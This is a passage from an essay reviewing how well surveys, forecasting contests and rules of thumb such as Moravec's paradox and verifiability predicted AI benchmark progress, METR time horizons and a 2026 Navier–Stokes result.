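Grace's team ran a much larger survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected names from six leading publication venues and offered each participant $50. About 15% of those reached replied, giving 2,778 responses. Each task received around 250 estimates, so chance affected the results much less than in 2016.

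The respondents' forecast for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for single tasks changed much less. According to Grace and colleagues, forecasts for the 32 repeated milestones moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The team also added seven tasks, most of them in computing, and told respondents to imagine that AI would get a short instruction and no further help. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

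Grace and colleagues singled out three tasks with at least an even chance by 2028, and AI appears to have done two of them already:

- **Build a website that takes payments, from scratch.** Met. This is now routine work for AI agents that write software.
- **Download a language model and fine-tune it**, which means training it further to improve its score on some test. Met, for the same reason.
- **Write a song that listeners cannot tell from a popular musician's own new work.** Unclear, as in the 2016 list.

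The two successes came at least a year before the end of the period. This is consistent with accurate forecasts, since a task with an even chance of being achieved by 2028 could be achieved in 2026. Two or three tasks are far too few to judge calibration.

The respondents again put mathematics too late. They were asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem without human help, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. As Grace and colleagues point out, they expected this about twenty years after AI could write a bestselling novel, but it took three years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company's agents reached the proposed solution in 88 hours. People still argue about how much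 of the credit belongs to earlier human research.

This error is harder to excuse than the one in 2016. The 2023 respondents had seen language models improve quickly at school mathematics, and about ten times as many people contributed to each estimate. A larger sample reduces random error but cannot correct a mistake that most people in the field share.

### Why "every task" and "every job" gave different dates

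The survey's most quoted results are its forecasts of when AI will reach human level. The forecast date was 69 years later when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, and the gap was even wider in the earlier surveys. The table gives the years by which respondents thought each outcome had a 10% and a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
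|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The order of the questions may explain much of the gap. Before the question about every occupation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for that too, so they had just considered the hardest case when they reached the main question. People asked about every task did not get these earlier questions. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out some reasons for a late date.

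Alexander's more general explanation is that few people have a settled view on when machines will do everything, so they make up an answer on the spot, and small differences in wording change it a lot. The 2023 survey supports this, since fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016, answers also varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

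Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation, so the earlier date fits better with what researchers had seen in their own work. This is only weak support, because reaching human level in one area of AI is much less than reaching it in everything.

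Respondents' estimates for individual occupations also show which jobs they expected AI to take over first. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents from Europe, North America and Asia all expected AI researchers to be the last of the four occupations to become replaceable, in 80 to 124 years. Europeans and North Americans put truck drivers first, in 11 to 13 years, while respondents from Asia gave truck drivers and shop assistants almost the same date, about 10 years away. Respondents in 2023 could write in jobs they expected to be among the last that machines would take over. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77).

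## Could forecasters tell which benchmarks would fall first?

Grace's surveys didn't reward researchers for accurate predictions, but forecasting contests do, sometimes with money. Many contests ask forecasters to predict a benchmark score, which is easier to judge than whether a robot folds laundry well enough. Several contests since 2021 have covered AI benchmarks, with deadlines from a few months to several years away. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and language in 2022, came close on several benchmarks in 2025, and underestimated progress again in 2026.

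### A mathematics score three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI would achieve on four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table gives their central forecasts for June 2022.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
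|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The image and video forecasts were fairly good, but the results for MATH and MMLU were far outside the range forecasters considered likely. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They had predicted a score of just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt, whose group created the benchmark, had been surprised that the forecast was so high.

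Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which may have made the errors look worse. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its forecasters faced no such limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% in 2026.

The forecast's accuracy also depended on the exact deadline. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high if the question had closed a day earlier. Scores can jump whenever a laboratory releases a new model, so how accurate a forecast looks on a single date depends partly on luck. The longer-range forecast was wrong either way, since scores on MATH reached the level predicted for 2025 three years early.

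Forecasters predicted scores, which imply an order. They expected MATH to have a lower score in 2025 than any of the other three benchmarks would have in 2022, but it improved the most in the first year. They had predicted a score 58 points higher for the altered photographs, the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had made a similar mistake, expecting too little progress in language and mathematics and too much in visual tasks.

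### Steinhardt's own forecasts

The forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022 for June 2023 were much better. He gave a probability for every possible score. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had thought a lower score 41% likely. The MMLU result fell at the 66th. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect errors of that size. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well.

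Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but were again far off on MMLU. In July their central forecast was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out that this was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Two good forecasts could be luck, but he had also written down his reasons, and they were mostly right. He expected progress on MMLU to come mostly from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4, which is one, set the record with no special training for the test. For MATH, he listed most of the right sources of improvement, but he forgot that developers would train larger models on more text. He also expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, and most of them did.

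One contestant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI announced it.

### The 2022 tournament

A larger contest began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in the fields the questions covered. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the four AI outcomes the paper highlights.

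| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and several systems got full marks a year later. On the gold-medal question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

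The superforecasters may have done worse partly because they had missed a recent result. Google's model had just scored 50.3% on MATH when they made their first forecasts, around July 2022, but they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after more of them had heard about Google's result. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they already knew about it.

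The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the experts did worse on some questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' estimate and sixty times the actual amount. Experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI is therefore weak evidence that they understood it better.

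Most individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy a great deal, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. A trend line would not necessarily have predicted the AI results, though. In early 2022, a line through the few MATH scores then available would have been almost flat.

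The tournament is a poor test of whether forecasters could predict the order in which benchmarks would fall, because its AI questions had fixed dates and forecasters underestimated progress on all four. But both groups were least surprised by the reading test and most surprised by the olympiad, which again suggests that people expect AI to master difficult mathematics later than it does.

### Better forecasts for 2025

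The best results so far come from a survey in which AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for four of the benchmarks. The starting scores for all but OSWorld include the results of o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024.

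| Benchmark | Task | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

Forecasters predicted almost as much improvement as occurred on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and about three-quarters as much on OSWorld. But on SWE-Bench they predicted a rise of 16 points, and the actual rise was only 9.

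The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. People who answered before o3 came out were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median happened to match the result almost exactly. The analyst at Epoch AI had personally expected a score above 50%, and now thinks o3's sudden jump was misleading.

Small forecasting errors on the other benchmarks also mean little. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks midway through the year, and Epoch AI recorded the final score as 66.3% before correcting it to 72.6%.

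Forecasters who underestimated OSWorld scores tended to think that models would struggle to read a screen. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of the work by typing commands instead. On SWE-Bench, people expected fast progress because companies compete for the top score and because scores often climb quickly once models can solve most of a benchmark. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and cannot fully explain why the score stayed so low. Between them, models had solved 87% of the problems, so faulty problems don't explain why the best model reached only 81%.

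Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did. The average across the survey's five benchmarks was about 81%, which is close to perfect calibration. However, everyone who answered a question was predicting the same number, so if one score had been ten points higher, a large share of the ranges for that benchmark would have been wrong.

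The survey is also a small test of whether forecasters could predict the order of benchmark scores. Excluding RE-Bench, which uses a different scale, they correctly expected SWE-Bench to have the highest score, followed by OSWorld and then FrontierMath. With the survey's hacking benchmark included, they ordered five of the six pairs correctly (83%), missing only that hacking would overtake programming. That is far better than the AI researchers managed in 2016. But the forecast order matched the order of the starting scores, so copying the ranking from the start of the year would have worked equally well.

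Forecasters had some idea which benchmark would move fastest. They correctly expected the biggest rise on OSWorld, which had almost the same starting score as FrontierMath.

The forecasters predicted most of the scores closely but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents had started from an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would only have raised their forecast to about $19 billion. The pattern was different in radiology, where hospitals kept hiring doctors while the software improved.

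### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI improving so quickly that it surpasses people at everything within about three years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on everything it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and seven of those were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly right. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the company reached about $20 billion.

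*AI 2027* was more accurate about the order in which AI systems would become useful. It predicted that specialised coding and research agents would become useful while general assistants that book travel or order food struggled to find users, which is roughly what happened in 2025. But AI helped much more with writing code than with the rest of AI research, and its authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up that research.

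### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon instead of a benchmark score. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and the AI may take much less. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers fit a curve to each model's results on more than a hundred software tasks. The curve can be written as:

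P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 0.5. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than h. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster behind Planned Obsolescence, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case progress was speeding up. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

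The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel made a similar mistake that spring. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

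These forecasts are now almost certainly too low. METR released its latest results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and METR's earlier plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling at that rate since May, it is now about 10 hours and will be about 12 at the end of December. These figures are extrapolated, but progress would have had to nearly stop in May for the panel to be right.

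The panel's median expert also gave 2030 as the year AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. By the same extrapolation, AI passed eight hours in October 2026.

People who expected very fast progress overestimated it. According to the AI Futures Project, the pace in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. That is ten times the extrapolated figure, while the panel's forecast is less than a third of the extrapolated figure.

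### Problems with measuring time horizons

All these figures are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and has since added longer ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but including failed human attempts, which METR had left out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would put the May result at 4 hours or more, above all three of the panel's medians. Forecasts of how fast horizons grow are therefore easier to grade than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

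Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to expect horizons to grow more slowly after 30 minutes, but growth did not slow.

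METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In one of its November tests that depended on judgement, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Nobody could have worked out how well AI would do at designing tests from a correct forecast of the time horizon.

### A prize problem within a year

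In August and September 2025, the panel also forecast the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed.

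Human mathematicians contributed to that solution, but it still seems to be what the panel was asked about, because the question counted substantial help from AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the work a milestone and notes that OpenAI's paper describes it as the product of mathematicians and AI models working together.

The official answer for 2027, however, will almost certainly be no, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. According to MathWorld, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute therefore could not accept a solution published in September 2026 before September 2028.

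Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, noticed this rule. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance of success by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The rule made success by 2027 nearly impossible, so his 2% will earn an excellent Brier score even though AI solved the problem in time. Experts who gave 10% probably hadn't fully accounted for the rule. Their number is therefore closer to a forecast of whether AI would solve the problem, and for that it was too low.

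The forecasters who gave higher probabilities often relied on the same evidence. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on the forecast. Many sceptics didn't mention it, or dismissed it as self-promotion, which is often wise, as the promises about driverless cars showed. But Hassabis had the right problem and nearly the right date, as a different company published a solution 20 months after his statement.

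Sceptics pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, and that models could solve fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. One expert wrote that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Others thought solving another would require an entirely new kind of AI.

A smaller group of 17 people had answered a stricter question on Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). It required AI to solve one of the problems independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median date was December 2035. OpenAI acknowledges human help in its paper, so the question may stay open.

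The panel also expected AI to do well on FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days, before it solved a Millennium problem that no mathematician had solved. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 and probably still not to have solved a Millennium problem by then. The best score was about 41% at the end of 2025, and the Navier–Stokes solution came eight months later, so a modest benchmark score did not mean that the harder achievement was far away.

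### Why were the forecasts for 2025 closer?

Other short-range forecasts have missed badly, so a short wait does not explain why the AI Digest forecasts did so well. Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting less than a year ahead when they missed the MATH score by 38 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did badly over an even shorter period on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score was only five problems out of 15, so chance may have helped.

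The participants in the AI Digest survey don't seem to have been unusually skilled either. They were volunteers, most with short careers in AI, while the superforecasters who did worse in the 2022 tournament had long records of accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later. Cotra ranked high in 2025 but made a large error in 2026.

Information about recent progress is a better explanation. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, all with very low scores, so forecasters had no trend to extend. By early 2025 forecasters had a series of results on SWE-Bench and knew how good o3 was. In the AI Digest survey, many of the people whose hacking forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend. Steinhardt's forecasts also improved in 2022, after he had spent a year watching scores closely and working out where the next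 gains would come from.

But FrontierMath does not fit this explanation well, because the benchmark was only about a month old when o3's score arrived, and the forecast for it was nearly perfect. The time horizon doesn't fit either, because it had the longest and clearest trend of all, and forecasts were still too low when the doubling became faster. A firmer answer would require the same people to predict the same benchmarks over several lengths of time, with and without seeing recent scores. The contests so far have used different people and different benchmarks, so some of the difference between 2022 and 2025 may come from the organisers' choice of questions.

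## Does any rule explain the order in which tasks fell?

People forecasting benchmark scores for 2025 could look at recent results, but there are no such results for a task that no machine has managed yet, so forecasters often use rules of thumb about which tasks are easy to automate. Four of these rules have been especially popular. Each fits some famous cases but would have badly misled anyone who relied on it alone.

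### Hard for people, hard for machines

The simplest rule is that the tasks people find hardest will also take longest to automate. If so, a machine that can do what only the cleverest people can do will soon be able to do everything else. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for a charitable funder, quotes a history of the field which says that many early researchers believed whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. The history adds that plenty of brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

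In November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four specific predictions for the next ten years. Simon delivered them in a speech in Pittsburgh, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints them.

| Prediction for 1967 | Result |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
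| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 on a stricter reading |
| A computer will write music that critics think has considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or something close to it | Has not happened |

The date for the theorem depends on what counts as discovering one. In 1996 a program called EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that mathematicians had failed to answer for about sixty years, but people had stated the problem and chosen it for the program. The music prediction is even vaguer. Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting". The psychology prediction was really about what psychologists would choose to do.

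Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence, because programs could already find proofs in logic, play a fair game of checkers and design small electric motors. Simon and Newell expected computers to move on soon to what they called ill-structured problems, where nobody can put the goal into numbers. One of their examples was an executive searching for the words to draft a sick-leave policy. ChatGPT made it easy to get a usable draft of such a policy 25 years after a computer beat the world chess champion.

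Simon predicted the order much better than the timing. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and critics have quoted the line against him ever since. Muehlhauser shows that the passage goes on to list the work where people would keep the greatest advantage, including handling rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and providing services face to face. The list describes 2026 fairly well, and it contradicts the idea that machines take the easiest jobs first.

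The simple rule that AI masters tasks in order of their difficulty for people still influences forecasts. The researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master mathematics last and laundry folding early. The rule works fairly well within one subject. AI matched the best students in the Putnam competition before it proved publishable theorems, and the models that METR tests fail more often on longer software tasks. The rule fails when forecasters compare different kinds of task, such as proving a theorem and folding shirts.

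### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec reversed the rule in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described the experience behind it. In the early 1970s, research groups attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 his university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only machine robotics had produced for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

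Moravec's explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection made large parts of the brain extremely good at both. People don't notice how remarkable these abilities are because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can match them much more easily. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

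In a 1997 passage reprinted in *AI: The Great Flood*, Hans Moravec described the order in which computers master tasks as a landscape. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks.

Much of Moravec's ordering has held up. Chess programs came long before useful household robots, and Frey and Osborne would have done better in 2013 if their scores for roofers and cooks had followed it. Computer vision is the clearest exception, because programs got much better at recognising objects in about 2012, years before AI could write an essay or solve olympiad problems. Holding a conversation in text, which is at least part of social interaction, also came earlier than the ordering suggests.

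The dates Moravec predicted don't fit his paradox either. In 1991 he expected that between about 2000 and 2010 there would be general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He expected reasoning programs to keep improving in the meantime, but to need information that people had prepared for them until about 2030 to 2040, when robots could supply it. Language models can now answer a carelessly worded question about how to cook almost anything, but robots still can't reliably cook dinner in an ordinary kitchen.

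A lack of computing power did not hold the robots back. Moravec thought the first generation of robots would need a billion operations a second and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. A single modern AI chip far exceeds both figures.

### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to show a paradox.

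He is right about tasks in general, but this matters less for forecasting, because forecasters mostly get questions about tasks that interest researchers. A rule that worked only for those tasks would still be useful. Computer vision is a bigger problem for the paradox, since it was once a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in narrow domains with fixed rules and failed on problems that needed common sense. A machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities it depends on. Narayanan wrote that AI that could replace human experts in open-ended areas such as law or scientific research was still far off.

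The mathematical results of 2026 count partly against his argument, since a language model with no body has solved research problems. But language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and a proof follows fixed rules even when finding it takes imagination. Legal work would be a better test of his argument.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to repair the evolutionary explanation. The human genome holds far too little information to specify all the brain's connections, so evolution must have improved how the brain learns instead of storing finished skills in it. Erdil adds that the explanation applies only to old skills that also made a large difference to survival or reproduction, as seeing and moving did.

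Erdil suggests looking at how much better the best people are at a task than the typical person with the same training. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, while healthy people differ much less in how well they walk. A large gap suggests that evolution has done little to perfect the skill, so AI should master it sooner, especially if developers have far more training examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

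On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate mathematical reasoning, software engineering and digital art before car repair, plumbing and surgery. The order has been right so far. It was also nearly the opposite of what AI researchers had told Grace's team a year earlier, when they most often named computing and mathematical jobs as among the last to be automated. But language models could already write code in 2024, so part of the forecast only extended a visible trend. Predictions based on the gap between people can also be wrong. A few investors do far better than the rest, but Narayanan gives predicting stock prices as an example of a task that is hard for AI too.

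### One second of thought

Andrew Ng, who ran AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, proposed a rule based on time. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), an article for business readers, he wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He was still recommending the rule the following January, according to Fortune (2017).

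Ng was describing supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A program that tags photographs needs tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and one that recognises speech needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. The method suits tasks that require only a quick judgement because people can label huge numbers of examples.

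The rule was a good summary of what AI could do in 2016. It did not cover slower tasks, but a reader could easily conclude that they were safe from automation and so expect essays and proofs to come very late. Extending the rule to long work, because a language model writes an essay in quick steps of one short piece of text each, would make it cover nearly every task and leave it unable to predict their order.

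The time a decision takes is also no guide to how reliable a machine has to be. Most of a driver's decisions take less than a second, and Ng expected large numbers of self-driving cars by 2019. But a program that gets 99.9% of its decisions right still makes about one mistake in every 1,000, and one mistake on the road can kill someone.

### Answers that a computer can check

A newer proposal is that AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers. Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (November 2025), presents this as the successor to the rule about routine work. Developers can now train a program by letting it practise, so being able to verify the result matters more than being able to write out the steps. The program must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each one.

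In reinforcement learning, a language model tries a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with built-in tests. It is harder to apply to legal arguments, because nobody can generate millions of them and find out at once which are good. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* links the method to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42.

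Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), gives five conditions that make a task easy to train:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers, not only pass or fail them.

A new diet fails these conditions, since anyone can invent one in a minute but finding out whether it works takes years.

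Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore leaves out most of the tasks that could prove him wrong, which is the same fault Narayanan found in Moravec's sample. Neither Wei nor Karpathy tested the idea on tasks chosen in advance.

METR's November results come closer to testing the rule. AI kept improving quickly at tasks that a computer can score but failed at test design, which takes judgement. Although this is one comparison judged by a single organisation, it fits the rule.

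School essays fit the rule less well. No program can reliably tell a good history essay from a mediocre one, but AI could write good ones about two years before it reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard, probably because its training data contained enormous numbers of essays to imitate. Karpathy allows for this: he says AI must learn unverifiable tasks by imitation or by carrying over skills from other tasks. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because an early success that ease of checking can't explain can be attributed to plentiful data instead.

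Angry Birds is also a problem for Wei's rule. The game gives an immediate score, a program can replay it endlessly, and everybody agrees on what winning means. It meets all five of Wei's conditions, yet people still beat AI at it. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. He may still be right, but only if someone wants to solve this one.

### The four rules side by side

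The table is an illustration, made with hindsight, of whether each rule would have put a task early or late. The one-second column follows the common reading of that rule, in which tasks that take people longer than a second come late. In the last column, a task comes early only if its results can be checked automatically and data is plentiful.

| Task | AI's success | Hard for people, so late | Moravec's paradox | One-second rule | Checking and data |
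|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the chess champion | 1997 | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Recognise objects in photographs | About 2012 | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Beat a top Go player | 2016 | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Drive without a human driver | 2020, in part of Phoenix | Early | Late | Early | Late |
| Write simple programs | 2021 | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Write a good school essay | 2023 | Late | Early | Late | Middle |
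| Win olympiad gold in mathematics | 2025 | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | Probably not yet | Early | Late | No prediction | Late |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | Not yet | Early | Late | Late | Early |

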